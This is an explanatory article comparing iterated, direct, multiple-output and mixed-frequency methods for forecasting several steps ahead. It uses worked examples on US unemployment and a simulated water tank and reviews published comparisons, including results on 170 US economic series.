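# Iterated, direct and mixed-frequency forecasts several steps ahead, and how the best choice changes with the horizon

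## The ways to forecast several steps ahead

A time series is a set of measurements taken at regular intervals, such as a country's monthly unemployment rate or a river's hourly level. The simplest forecast is of the next value, but many decisions depend on later ones. A central bank that changes interest rates today cares about inflation a year or more from now, and a town on a rising river needs to know tomorrow's level as well as the level in an hour. The forecast horizon, h, is the number of steps from the last observation to the value being forecast. There are several ways to forecast more than one step ahead, and they can give different forecasts from the same data and the same kind of model.

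The US unemployment rate fell to 4% in November 2026, according to the Associated Press' *November jobs report* (2026). A forecaster might use that figure to predict the rate for May 2027. Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006) open *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods* with the same kind of task, forecasting unemployment six months ahead.

The most obvious method is an iterated forecast, which uses a model that predicts next month from recent months. The forecaster runs the model once to get December, feeds the December forecast back in as if it were data to get January, and carries on until May. A direct forecast skips the months in between. The forecaster pairs each month in the historical record with the month half a year later and fits a model to those pairs. A multiple-output forecast comes from a single model that returns all six months, December to May, at once.

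These methods can all work from monthly data alone. A mixed-data sampling (MIDAS) regression adds data that arrive more often. For example, a forecaster might regress May's unemployment on the latest fifty weekly counts of new benefit claims. Fifty separate coefficients would be too many to estimate well, so the weights on the weeks follow a smooth curve with a few parameters.

### The formulas

Write y(t) for the value at time t, and put a hat on anything forecast. The past values that enter a model are its lags. An autoregression with p lags, or AR(p), predicts the next value as a constant plus a weighted sum of the last p values:

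ŷ(t+1) = a + φ₁y(t) + φ₂y(t−1) + … + φₚy(t−p+1)

The forecaster chooses a and the weights φ by least squares, which means making the sum of squared one-step errors over the historical record as small as possible. For an iterated forecast the same equation then runs forward:

ŷ(t+h) = a + φ₁ŷ(t+h−1) + φ₂ŷ(t+h−2) + … + φₚŷ(t+h−p)

The equation uses observed values for months that have already happened. Once h exceeds p, every input is itself a forecast. Ben Taieb, Bontempi and colleagues (2011), in *A review and comparison of strategies for multi-step ahead time series forecasting*, identify this range as the one where accumulating errors do most harm. They call the method "recursive", as does most of the machine-learning literature. Econometricians also use that word for re-estimating a model each time a new observation comes in, and a paper can use both senses.

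A direct forecast keeps observed values on the right-hand side and changes the target:

ŷ(t+h) = b + r₁y(t) + r₂y(t−1) + … + rₚy(t−p+1)

Here b and the weights r are specific to one horizon, so a forecaster who wants forecasts for every month up to horizon H has to fit H of these equations, each by minimising its own h-step errors.

The multiple-output version, which often goes by the abbreviation MIMO (multi-input multi-output), has a function F that returns a whole list:

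(ŷ(t+1), ŷ(t+2), …, ŷ(t+H)) = F(y(t), y(t−1), …, y(t−p+1))

If F is linear and the forecaster fits it by ordinary least squares, the coefficients are the same as those from H separate direct regressions on the same rows of data. The results differ when the horizons share part of the model, such as the hidden layers of a neural network. According to Ben Taieb and colleagues, the benefit of this approach is that it keeps the dependence between neighbouring future values, and the drawback is that it forces one model structure on every horizon. Hybrids of these strategies also exist. A recent variant, described in *Continuous Horizon Forecasting* (Wolff, Zackrone and colleagues, 2026), trains a single model with the horizon h as a numeric input, so a user can request a forecast for step 3 or step 3.5.

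Forecasters must also choose the number of lags, commonly with an information criterion such as AIC or BIC, which rewards a close fit and penalizes each extra lag. Marcellino and colleagues compute the criterion from one-step errors for the iterated model and from h-step errors for the direct one. The two methods can therefore select different numbers of lags for the same series, and a comparison between them is then partly a comparison of lag lengths.

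A one-step model can forecast any horizon without refitting, while a direct or multiple-output model can forecast only the horizons it was built for. But extra predictors are easier to use in a direct regression. If job vacancies help to predict unemployment, an iterated forecast of unemployment needs a forecast of vacancies at each intermediate step, which usually means modelling the two series together. The direct regression needs only the vacancies already on record.

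Many economic series drift without a fixed mean, so Marcellino and colleagues model changes in these series instead of levels. Their iterated forecast adds up the predicted changes for each of the next h months. Their direct regression predicts the total change over those h months in one step, but its predictors are still recent monthly changes.

The idea of fitting a model for the forecast horizon goes back to Cox (1961), who raised it for exponential smoothing (forecasting from an average that gives recent values the most weight), and to Klein (1968), who suggested it for dynamic economic models. Both proposals differed somewhat from the modern method. According to Chevillon (2005), *Direct multi-step estimation and forecasting*, Cox showed that the parameters of the forecasting rule should depend on the horizon if the mean of the series can shift. In a 1971 version of the idea, Klein used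 a single coefficient α for an AR(1), predicted y(t+h) by αʰy(t), and chose α to keep the squared errors jointly small across all horizons from 1 to H. Today's direct forecast estimates a separate coefficient for each h instead of raising one coefficient to the power h.

### Five months of unemployment, carried forward three

The US unemployment rate from July to November 2026 was 4.1, 4.1, 4.2, 4.1 and 4.0 percent, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics figures on Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) page. Suppose someone hands the forecaster this AR(1), with coefficients invented for easy arithmetic:

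ŷ(t+1) = 0.45 + 0.9y(t)

The equation settles at 4.5, since 0.45 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.5, and each month the predicted rate moves a tenth of the remaining distance toward that level. Because the model has one lag, the forecast starts from only the last of the five observations, November's 4.0. The equation gives 4.05 for December. Putting 4.05 back in gives 4.095 for January, and repeating the step gives 4.1355 for February. Three more rounds give about 4.23 for May.

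Iterating is equivalent to using an equation for the longer horizon whose coefficients are derived from the one-step equation. The weight on November's rate is 0.9 at one step, 0.9² = 0.81 at two and 0.9³ = 0.729 at three. Direct forecasting estimates each horizon's weight separately, so the weights need not follow this pattern. For example, the regressions for two and three steps could give weights of 0.6 and 0.8, values chosen here to be uneven, with constants that keep the resting point at 4.5.

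| Month | Iterated, written as one equation | Iterated forecast | Direct equation | Direct forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December (h = 1) | 0.45 + 0.9y | 4.05 | 0.45 + 0.9y | 4.05 |
| January (h = 2) | 0.855 + 0.81y | 4.095 | 1.8 + 0.6y | 4.20 |
| February (h = 3) | 1.2195 + 0.729y | 4.136 | 0.9 + 0.8y | 4.10 |

One step ahead, the two methods give the same forecast, as they always do when they use the same lags and data. After that, the iterated path climbs smoothly, while the direct path jumps to 4.20 and falls back to 4.10. This kink arises because the January and February equations are not required to agree with each other, and it need not reflect anything in the economy. Ben Taieb and colleagues warn of this kind of broken curve.

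A direct regression may find 0.8 at three steps when the one-step model implies 0.729. The two would match if the data came from an AR(1) and the forecaster knew its coefficients exactly. The gap may be due to chance, since the direct regression uses fewer pairs. Five observations contain four one-step pairs (July with August, and so on) but only two three-step pairs, July with October and August with November. Real samples are longer and lose a smaller share of their pairs, but three-step pairs also overlap, so each new one adds less information than the count suggests. Or unemployment may not follow an AR(1), in which case 0.8 may be the better number. Marcellino and colleagues describe the choice of method as a trade-off between estimation variance and the bias of a wrong one-step model.

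### Scoring the forecasts

A model usually fits the data used to estimate it better than it predicts new data, so a fair comparison has to be out of sample. Marcellino and colleagues imitate a forecaster working in real time. To forecast the months of 1985, they estimate each model only on data up to December 1984, then move forward a month, re-estimate and forecast again. A direct twelve-month model is estimated on pairs of months a year apart. In December 1984, the last usable pair is December 1983 and December 1984, because later pairs include values still to be forecast.

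Each forecast date yields one error at horizon h, and the usual summary is the mean squared forecast error. Over n forecast dates it is

MSFE(h) = (1/n) × the sum of (ŷ(t+h) − y(t+h))²

Squaring makes one miss of 0.4 points count as much as four misses of 0.2. To compare methods across series with different units, researchers divide one method's mean squared forecast error (MSFE) by the other's. A relative MSFE of 0.9 for direct against iterated means that the direct forecasts had a mean squared error 10% lower. A ratio above 1 means that the iterated forecasts did better. Some papers report the square root (RMSE) instead, which makes the same gap look smaller, since a ratio of 0.81 in squared error is 0.90 in RMSE. The ratio does not show whether either method was accurate, because both may have done worse than repeating the last observed value.

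Published comparisons disagree about which method forecasts best. *Stratify* (Green, Stevens and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies that favour direct forecasts, others that favour multiple-output forecasts, and others that favour iterated ones. Some of this disagreement must come from real differences between data sets and models, but studies can also seem to disagree when a reader overlooks what each one measured.

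The commonest slip concerns the horizon. "Error at horizon 24" can mean the error of the 24th step alone, or the average error over steps 1 to 24. Marcellino and colleagues report the single step. Wolff and colleagues use both kinds of measure in one paper, a mean squared error at a given h in their theory and an RMSE pooled over a set of horizons in their simulations. The two can even pick different winners. Go back to August 2026, when the rate was 4.1, and use the invented equations to forecast the three months that followed:

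| Month | Actual rate | Iterated forecast | Squared error | Direct forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September (h = 1) | 4.2 | 4.140 | 0.0036 | 4.140 | 0.0036 |
| October (h = 2) | 4.1 | 4.176 | 0.0058 | 4.260 | 0.0256 |
| November (h = 3) | 4.0 | 4.208 | 0.0434 | 4.180 | 0.0324 |
| Average of the three | | | 0.0176 | | 0.0205 |

At step 3 the direct forecast is more accurate, with a relative squared error of 0.75. Averaged over steps 1 to 3 it is less accurate, at 1.17, because of its poor October forecast. One forecast date is too few to judge either method, but the same reversal can happen with averages over hundreds of dates. Averaging over steps also hides the step at which a method starts to fail, which a forecaster needs to know when choosing a method by horizon.

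### Two meanings of "direct"

Marcellino and colleagues use "direct forecast" to mean a regression of the distant value on recent data at the original frequency. Finance researchers sometimes use the term differently. In *Multi-Period Forecasts of Variance*, Ghysels, Rubia and Valkanov (2009) forecast the variance of stock returns over the next k trading days, where k runs from 5 to 60. Their direct method adds daily returns together into k-day returns, fits a GARCH model to that shorter series and forecasts one step ahead. In a GARCH model, the next period's variance depends on recent squared returns and recent variance. Their iterated method fits the GARCH model to daily returns, forecasts the variance for each of the next k days and adds up the forecasts.

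Aggregating the data first discards information. Ghysels and colleagues have 10,920 daily returns from 1963 to 2005, which make 2,184 weekly returns but only 182 returns at 60 days. Aggregation also removes the order of events inside each block. A 60-day return does not show whether the turbulence came in the first week or the last, although the last week is more useful for predicting what comes next. A direct regression in the sense of Marcellino and colleagues keeps both the individual observations and their order. The most similar method in the variance study is the MIDAS regression, which predicts the k-day variance from individual daily squared returns. A poor score for "direct" forecasts in that study is therefore evidence against aggregating the data first, but provides little evidence about regressing a distant value on all the recent observations.

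Papers on neural networks use the word "direct" even more loosely. *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (2026) defines direct and multiple-output strategies separately, but then calls it "direct multi-step forecasting" when a model outputs all its steps in a single pass, which by its own definitions is the multiple-output strategy. The safest way to identify the strategy in any of these papers is to ignore the label and check what goes into the model, at what frequency, and how many future values come out.

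## Where the errors come from, worked on small series

A forecast several steps ahead can miss for three reasons. New shocks will hit the series before the target date, and no method can foresee them. The model may be wrong in a way that more data would not cure. And the forecaster has only a limited record from which to estimate the coefficients. Green, Day and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, write the expected squared error as the sum of these parts:

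expected squared error = irreducible noise + structural gap + estimation variance

The noise is the same for every method. The structural gap is the extra error a strategy makes even with its best possible coefficients, and estimation variance is the extra error from estimating those coefficients on a finite sample. The conventional view is that iterated forecasts have the larger gap and direct forecasts have the larger variance. This is easy to check on a small invented series, because its true process is known and the errors follow from a few lines of algebra.

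### A wrong one-step model

Take a large tank of water whose temperature drifts slowly. Each hour it keeps 95% of its deviation from the usual level, and a random disturbance comes on top. A cheap thermometer reads the temperature with an error that is independent from one hour to the next. Let y be the reading, measured from its mean and scaled to a variance of 1. The tank accounts for 0.7 of that variance and the thermometer for 0.3. Only the tank links one reading to a later one, so the correlation between readings h hours apart is

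ρ(h) = 0.7 × 0.95^h

The thermometer error pulls the correlation down from 1 to 0.665 in the first hour. After that it loses only 5% an hour.

A forecaster who ignores the thermometer error fits an AR(1). With plenty of data, least squares sets the coefficient to ρ(1) = 0.665, and iterating puts a weight of 0.665^h on the latest reading. The direct regression for horizon h finds the weight ρ(h) instead. Any forecast of the form w × y(t) has

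MSFE = 1 − ρ(h)² + (w − ρ(h))²

where 1 − ρ(h)² is the error of the best weight and the last term is the charge for using a different one. Findley (1983), in *On Using a Different Time Series Forecasting Model for Each Forecast Lead*, derived the cost of iteration from this identity: running a one-step AR(1) forward adds (ρ(1)^h − ρ(h))² times the variance of the series. For the tank, the relative MSFE is

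iterated / direct = 1 + (0.665^h − ρ(h))² / (1 − ρ(h)²)

| Horizon h | Iterated weight | Direct weight | Iterated MSFE | Direct MSFE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.665 | 0.558 | 0.558 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.442 | 0.632 | 0.637 | 0.601 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 0.130 | 0.542 | 0.876 | 0.707 | 1.24 |
| 6 | 0.086 | 0.515 | 0.918 | 0.735 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.017 | 0.419 | 0.986 | 0.824 | 1.20 |
| 20 | 0.000 | 0.251 | 1.000 | 0.937 | 1.07 |
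| 40 | 0.000 | 0.090 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.01 |

Measurement noise makes the decay look too fast in the one-step fit, so the iterated forecast returns to the mean far too early. By ten hours it is hardly better than always forecasting the mean, while the direct forecast still removes about 18% of the variance. The iterated forecast's extra error is largest at six hours and then falls, because the correct weight is shrinking too. At forty hours there is almost nothing left to predict, so the two forecasts have nearly the same error.

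Misspecification can also make an iterated forecast too persistent. Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control*, give an example with two hidden quantities. Each decays by a tenth per step, and the second feeds into the first. The forecaster sees only a noisy reading of the first. A one-lag model fitted to those readings has a coefficient of 0.99, although the underlying decay factor is 0.9. The system's correlations imply an iterated-to-direct ratio of about 1.21 at 20 steps and 1.32 near 40 steps, where the iterated forecast is about 31% worse than the plain mean. This penalty also fades, but at much longer horizons.

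More lags help in both cases. If the iterated and direct models for the tank each use two readings instead of one, the worst ratio falls from 1.25 to about 1.11 and now occurs at ten hours ahead. With several readings to average, a model can partly separate the tank's temperature from the thermometer's error. Some American price series seem to need long lags for a similar reason. But no finite number of lags is exactly right for the tank. For such processes, Marcellino and colleagues cite Bhansali's (1996) result that direct forecasts with lags chosen by AIC reach an efficiency bound below the bound for every iterated forecast.

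Green and colleagues find the same influence of measurement noise in simulated two-lag series. Large shocks to the process tend to favour iteration, and large measurement errors favour direct forecasts. Their formula for the irreducible noise does not give the lowest achievable error, because it assumes a forecaster who applies the true coefficients of the hidden process to the noisy readings. For the tank at one step, the true coefficient gives a weight of 0.95 and an error of 0.64, whereas ordinary least squares gives a weight of 0.665 and an error of 0.56. The true coefficient does worse because it gives too much weight to the noisy thermometer readings.

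Findley also tried the two methods on real data, choosing the number of lags separately for each horizon. The table gives the root mean squared error of the iterated forecasts divided by that of the direct forecasts.

| Series | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperatures of a chemical process | 1.001 | 1.036 | 1.043 |
| Annual sunspot numbers | 0.994 | 1.026 | 1.106 |

The sunspot figure at ten years corresponds to a 22% higher MSFE, close to the worst case for the tank, but this is weak evidence because it rests on only about eleven forecast dates, all within a few years of each other. The chemical series has around fifty forecast dates and a simple structure that two lags capture well. At ten steps, the direct forecast has an advantage of about 9% in MSFE on that series.

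### The cost of estimating each horizon separately

Now suppose that the forecaster has only T observations instead of unlimited data, and that the AR(1) is correct, with coefficient φ and no measurement noise. Both methods estimate the same weight, φ^h, and differ only in how precisely they do so.

The one-step estimate of φ has a variance of about (1 − φ²)/T. A small error d in φ changes φ^h by about hφ^(h−1) × d, so the variance of the iterated weight is roughly

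h²φ^(2h−2)(1 − φ²)/T

The direct weight is in effect the sample correlation at lag h. Its variance comes from a classical formula of Bartlett's:

(1/T) × [(1 + φ²)(1 − φ^(2h))/(1 − φ²) − 2hφ^(2h)]

With φ = 0.8 the two compare as follows.

| Horizon h | Iterated variance × T | Direct variance × T |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 4.27 |
| 20 | 0.03 | 4.55 |

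The iterated variance rises for a few steps and then falls towards zero, because any coefficient well below 1 is close to zero when raised to the twentieth power. With 100 observations, the estimate of φ will typically land between 0.74 and 0.86, which puts the iterated weight at 20 steps between 0.002 and 0.05, compared with a true weight of 0.01. The direct regression estimates this weight straight from the data, without raising a coefficient to a power, and will typically miss by about 0.2 in either direction.

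This large error in the weight makes the forecast only modestly worse. Since y has a variance of 1 here, the MSFE rises by the variance of the weight. With 100 observations, the direct forecast's MSFE is about 1.6% higher than the iterated forecast's at five steps and 4.5% higher at twenty. The gap would be larger with more lags, since each unnecessary lag adds another coefficient to estimate at every horizon.

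Direct regressions are less precise partly because their pairs of observations overlap. At 12 months, the errors of two neighbouring forecasts share eleven months of shocks. Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2010), in *Variable Selection, Estimation and Inference for Multi-period Forecasting Problems*, recover some of the lost precision by splitting the record into h sets of non-overlapping pairs and estimating them jointly. They also point out that a forecaster who imposes every link that a correct one-step model implies between the horizons gets the one-step model back. Findley had similarly found that a full likelihood for the h-step errors of an AR(1), with their overlap modelled correctly, leads in large samples to the one-step coefficient ρ(1), even when the AR(1) is wrong. Ignoring the overlap and the links between horizons makes direct regression less efficient but also more robust to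 a wrong one-step model.

The general result for correct models comes from Ing (2003), *Multistep Prediction in Autoregressive Processes*, and is restated in Ing (2004), *Selecting optimal multistep predictors for autoregressive processes of unknown order*. If both methods use the same number of lags, and that number is at least the true one, then in large samples estimation adds less error to the iterated forecast than to the direct one at every horizon beyond the first.

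The 2004 paper then gives exceptions that arise when the two methods use different numbers of lags. Suppose the next value depends only on the value before last, y(t+1) = a × y(t−1) + shock. The one-step model needs two lags, but the best forecast two steps ahead is a × y(t), which needs only one. Estimating the coefficients then adds expected squared error proportional to 1 for a direct regression on one lag, and to 1 + a² for the iterated two-lag model. With a = 0.8 that is 1 against 1.64, so the direct forecast is more accurate even though the iterated model is correct. Which method is more accurate can depend on the unknown coefficients, so Ing proposes choosing the lag length and the method together, based on each combination's accumulated squared errors in past forecasts.

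Somalwar and colleagues extend the comparison to systems of several variables and add a third method, which fits a one-step model by minimising its errors over all steps up to H. If the model is correct, the ordinary one-step fit has the lowest error in large samples, followed by the third method and then direct regression. If the forecaster sees only part of the system, the order reverses. Both orderings held in simulations averaged across 2,500 artificial data sets and in a smaller test with a nonlinear system. They also show that, for a single variable, the difference between the methods disappears as the coefficient approaches 1. With φ = 0.99 and h = 5, for example, the formulas above give variances of 0.46/T and 0.47/T.

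For the tank, we can compare the error from misspecification with the error from estimation. At 20 hours, the wrong one-step model adds 0.063 to the iterated forecast's MSFE. A more general version of Bartlett's formula puts the estimation variance of the direct weight at about 8/T, where T is the number of hourly readings, while that of the iterated weight is negligible. The direct forecast therefore needs roughly 130 readings to match the iterated one. With 100 readings its expected MSFE is about 1.02, slightly worse than forecasting the mean. With 200 it is 0.98, better than the iterated forecast. At five hours, misspecification adds so much error that about ten readings would be enough, although these formulas are only rough for samples that small. So with 100 readings of the same series and the same misspecified model, the direct forecast is better at five hours and the iterated forecast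 is better at 20.

### Whether iterated errors explode

Many papers describe iteration as far more dangerous than this. According to *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting*, it "accumulates errors geometrically with the horizon length". Moreira (2026), in *The Granularity Paradox*, goes further. If the true coefficient of an AR(1) is φ and the estimate is φ + δ, the part of the error at step h that comes from the wrong coefficient is

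φ^h × y − (φ + δ)^h × y

Moreira concludes that even a small δ "leads to exponential divergence" in a daily model run 365 steps ahead, whereas a monthly model run 12 steps ahead limits the divergence.

In a stationary series, meaning one that keeps returning to a fixed mean, the formula implies the opposite. Both φ and its estimate are then normally below 1 in size, so their powers and the difference between them shrink to zero. If φ is 0.95 and the estimate is 0.97, the difference in weights is 0.02 at one step and 0.15 at twelve. It peaks at 0.19 around step 25 and falls to about 0.000015 by step 365. The difference grows without limit only if the estimate is above 1. If φ is 0.99 and the estimate is 1.01, the estimated weight after 365 steps is about 38, while the true weight is 0.03. A forecaster can prevent this by checking the fitted coefficient before iterating.

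Switching from monthly to daily data does not by itself make an iterated forecast worse either. Suppose we sample the same AR(1) process daily instead of monthly, with 30 days to a month. The forecast needs 30 times as many steps, so the factor h² in the variance formula grows 900-fold. But T also grows 30-fold, and 1 − φ² shrinks by nearly the same factor, because the series changes much less in a day. These effects almost cancel. With a monthly coefficient of 0.95, the estimation variance at any given date is about 5% lower with daily data.

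A bound in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* shows when errors do explode. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a model whose one-step error is at most ε and whose output changes by at most L times any change in its input. After H steps the accumulated error is at most

ε × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1))

If L is 0.8, this sum never exceeds 5ε. If L is 1, it grows in proportion to the horizon. If L is 1.1, it reaches 57ε after 20 steps. Errors can therefore grow geometrically in systems that amplify small differences, such as the weather, but not indefinitely if both the series and its forecasts stay within a fixed range.

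Moreira tests the claim on Portuguese public contracts for IT services from 2012 to 2024, forecasting a year of spending with ten models and six sampling intervals, from annual to daily. The score is the error in the forecast total for the year, as a percentage of actual spending.

| Model | Monthly, 12 steps | Weekly, 52 steps | Daily, 365 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holt-Winters | 19.0% | 65.5% | 425.9% |
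| ARIMAX | 20.7% | 32.5% | 32.6% |
| LSTM | 19.7% | 34.6% | 4.4% |
| Linear regression on the date | 16.1% | 16.8% | 16.3% |

A misjudged trend could explain the first row, even though the error looks like exponential divergence. The Holt-Winters method usually extends a level, a trend and a seasonal pattern into the future, so a misjudged daily trend adds the same error at every step. That growth is linear, but over 365 days it could still ruin a forecast. The second row is hard to reconcile with the theory. ARIMAX is an autoregression with an extra predictor, so it feeds its forecasts back, yet its error barely changed over seven times as many steps. The LSTM, a neural network with an internal memory, did best on the longest run of steps, which Moreira attributes to the larger daily sample.

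Moreira takes the stability of linear regression as evidence that feedback causes the other models' problems. But the regression uses no past values, so it differs from those models in its inputs as well as in its lack of feedback. A cleaner test would run the same autoregression with and without feedback. The study also covers only one series and trains each neural network once, so the 4.4% may be partly due to luck.

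### Whether an iterated model can imitate a direct one

The tank's iterated forecast failed at five hours because it used a weight of 0.665⁵, or about 0.13, when the direct weight is about 0.54. A coefficient of 0.885 would have given the right weight, since 0.885⁵ is about 0.54. An iterated AR(1) can therefore match the direct forecast at that horizon if the forecaster chooses its coefficient to minimise five-step errors. *When are Direct Multi-step and Iterative Forecasts Identical?* makes the general point that differences in performance arise mainly from how the models are fitted, and that their size depends on how the model is misspecified. No single coefficient works at every horizon, though, because the tank needs 0.665 at one hour, 0.885 at five and 0.933 at twenty.

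Green and colleagues make a stronger claim, that with linear models the structural gap between iterated and direct forecasts is zero whatever the data. Their proof covers two lags and two steps. Iterating the model ŷ(t+1) = b₁y(t) + b₂y(t−1) once gives

ŷ(t+2) = (b₁² + b₂)y(t) + b₁b₂y(t−1)

For any pair of direct coefficients, finding a matching b₁ means solving a cubic equation, and a cubic with real coefficients always has at least one real solution. So for every direct model, there is an iterated model that reproduces it.

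The claim fails with a single lag. The iterated weight at two steps is then b², which cannot be negative, although the two-step correlation can be. If that correlation is −0.5, the best iterated AR(1) forecast is the mean, with an MSFE of 1, while the direct regression has an MSFE of 0.75. Findley described this case in 1983, and it arises at every even horizon.

Even where a matching model exists, one-step least squares may not find it. In the tank example with two lags, the best direct weights two hours ahead are 0.417 and 0.323. Solving the cubic shows that a single one-step model iterates to these weights, with coefficients −0.88 and −0.37. This model predicts a cold reading after a warm one, and the two reversals of sign cancel at the second step. Its one-step MSFE is about 4, eight times that of the ordinary fit, so least squares gives 0.44 and 0.34 instead. The resulting iterated forecast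 is 3% worse than the direct one at two hours. Green and colleagues define the structural gap by the best coefficients that the strategy allows, so the gap is zero here, but the loss from iterating the usual one-step fit remains even with unlimited data.

In a correctly specified linear autoregression, minimising one-step errors and minimising multi-step errors lead to the same forecast once the sample is large enough. *Time-Series Classification for Dynamic Strategies in Multi-Step Forecasting* (2024) therefore overgeneralises when it calls the recursive strategy asymptotically biased. Its reason, that minimising one-step errors does not guarantee the smallest multi-step errors, is correct but does not show that the strategy is biased in every case.

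### Nonlinear models

With a nonlinear model, iteration can go wrong even when the one-step model is perfect. Suppose that

y(t+1) = y(t)²/2 + e

where the shock e is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so that its variance is 1. If the latest value is 1, the mean of the next value is 0.5. Feeding 0.5 back into the equation gives a two-step forecast of 0.5²/2 = 0.125. But the next value will never be 0.5. It will be either 1.5 or −0.5, and the equation turns these into 1.125 and 0.125. Their average, 0.625, is the true mean two steps ahead. The plug-in forecast is too low because the square of an average is smaller than the average of the squares.

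The remedy is to simulate many paths forward, drawing a random shock at each step, and average their final values. In this example two paths, one for each value of the first shock, give the exact answer. Simulation requires a good description of the shocks, and it does not correct a wrong equation.

A direct regression avoids the plug-in error but has to fit a more complicated curve. The mean two steps ahead is y(t)⁴/8 + 1/2, so a regression with no terms above the square will misfit it, even though a squared term is enough for the one-step model. The highest power doubles with each further step. *Boosting multi-step autoregressive forecasts* (2014) notes more generally that nonlinear machine-learning models make it harder to choose between the strategies.

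Nonlinear models also make errors because they are trained on observed values but run forward on their own output. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) explains that the error from an imperfect model then interacts with the error in its input, which is inaccurate from the second step on.

These inputs are systematically smoother than real data because they are forecasts. In an AR(1) with φ = 0.8, the five-step forecasts have only 11% of the variance of the series. A linear model applies the same weights to smooth and jagged inputs, so smoothness does not make a correct linear model's forecasts worse. A neural network trained only on jagged inputs may respond badly to smooth ones. Simulated paths reduce this problem because they are about as jagged as the data. Another option is to train the network through the iteration, so that it learns from its own outputs.

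Iteration can also help a nonlinear model, by giving it terms that it would otherwise lack. Green and colleagues illustrate this with a product of two lags:

ŷ(t+1) = b₁y(t) + b₂y(t−1) + b₃y(t)y(t−1)

Putting the first forecast back into the equation and collecting terms gives

ŷ(t+2) = (b₁² + b₂)y(t) + b₁b₂y(t−1) + b₃(b₁ + b₂)y(t)y(t−1) + b₁b₃y(t)² + b₃²y(t)²y(t−1)

The paper incorrectly gives the first two coefficients as b₁ + b₂² and 2b₁b₂. When b₃ is zero, they should reduce to the linear formula, but they don't. With b₁ = 0.4 and b₂ = 0.2, the correct values are 0.36 and 0.08, not 0.44 and 0.16. The appendix repeats the error when it describes a simulation comparing the two strategies across random coefficients, so those results may also be wrong.

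The argument still holds after the correction. The iterated forecast has five terms but only three free parameters. It can therefore fit some curves that a direct model with the original three terms cannot, but its five coefficients cannot vary independently. The direct model can set its three coefficients freely but has no squared terms. Either may come closer to the truth, depending on the data. Plugging in a forecast for the unknown y(t+1) causes no bias at two steps here, because y(t+1) enters the equation only to the first power. At three steps it does, because the equation multiplies two unknown values.

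To test whether iteration can reduce bias in practice, Green and colleagues trained small neural networks on the first 60% of ETTm1, a widely used set of electricity transformer readings, and tested them on the rest. Each network received the latest 50 readings and had a single hidden layer of two units, so that its capacity rather than the amount of data would limit its accuracy. The researchers forecast two steps ahead and repeated each run with 50 random seeds. On average, the iterated networks had lower training and test errors than the direct ones, but their test errors varied more from seed to seed. Green and colleagues conclude that iteration can have lower bias and higher variance than direct forecasting, the reverse of the conventional wisdom.

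The design limits what can be concluded from this result. The researchers ran the iterated network forward two steps and trained it on the errors of both, rather than on one-step errors alone. This is the third method of Somalwar and colleagues, and it removes the main source of bias in the tank example. The "direct" network was a multiple-output model that predicted both future values at once with two hidden units, while the iterated network could use its two units at each step. The iterated network's advantage may therefore come from having more effective capacity in a deliberately tiny model, and a wider network might not show it. The variance result is also indirect, because it uses the spread of test scores between seeds, while the paper defines estimation variance as the spread of the forecasts themselves.

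## 170 American economic series, up to two years ahead

Whether iterated or direct forecasts are more accurate on economic data depends on how wrong the usual one-step models are, which cannot be determined from theory alone. Marcellino and colleagues compared the two methods on 170 monthly US series running from 1959 to 2002. The set consists of 38 series on income, output and sales, 27 on employment, 37 on construction, inventories and orders, 33 on interest rates and asset prices, and 35 on prices, wages and money. The largest earlier test they knew of, by Kang (2003), covered nine series and had mixed results.

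For most series, the first forecast dates from January 1979 and uses about twenty years of data. The horizons are 3, 6, 12 and 24 months. Marcellino and colleagues fitted every model in four ways: with 4 lags, with 12 lags, and with up to 12 lags chosen by either AIC or BIC. BIC penalizes extra lags more heavily than AIC, so it tends to choose fewer. The table gives the MSFE of the direct forecast divided by that of the iterated forecast, averaged over the 170 series.

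| Lags | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| 12 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| BIC | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.05 |
| AIC | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.09 |

Up to a year ahead, the choice of method changes the average error by at most 3%. At two years, the iterated forecasts are more accurate on average under every lag rule. The water tank with only 100 readings showed the same pattern. The gap between methods varies much more across individual series than the averages suggest. With four lags at 24 months, the direct forecast's MSFE was at least 15% lower than the iterated forecast's for a tenth of the series and at least 23% higher for another tenth.

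Marcellino and colleagues also counted which of the eight combinations of method and lag rule had the lowest MSFE for each series. An iterated forecast came first for 70% of the series at 3 months, 75% at 6, 79% at 12 and 81% at 24. The shares for direct forecasts were 33%, 31%, 25% and 22%, and the totals exceed 100% because of ties. Many of the series rise and fall together with the business cycle, so these counts are less decisive than they look.

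If the one-step model were correct, estimation error alone would put the ratio above 1, so a ratio of 1.00 does not show that the model is correct. Marcellino and colleagues used a bootstrap simulation to find out how far above 1 the ratio would be. They fitted an autoregression to each series, then used these equations to generate 170 artificial series and ran the full forecast comparison on them, repeating the simulation 200 times. The artificial shocks were correlated across series, as in the real data, and their variances changed after 1982.

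With four lags, none of the 200 simulations produced a mean ratio as low as the actual 1.00 at 12 months. The four-lag models are therefore wrong enough to offset the extra estimation error of direct forecasting at that horizon. At 24 months, the actual ratio of 1.05 was not unusual, since 83% of the simulated ratios were lower. With 12 lags, the actual ratio was higher than all 200 simulated ratios at every horizon, so direct regressions did worse on the real data than they would have if the iterated model had been exactly right. Estimation error in a stable model cannot explain that, so the simulation probably leaves out some feature of the real series that hurts direct regressions with many lags.

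### Prices, wages and money

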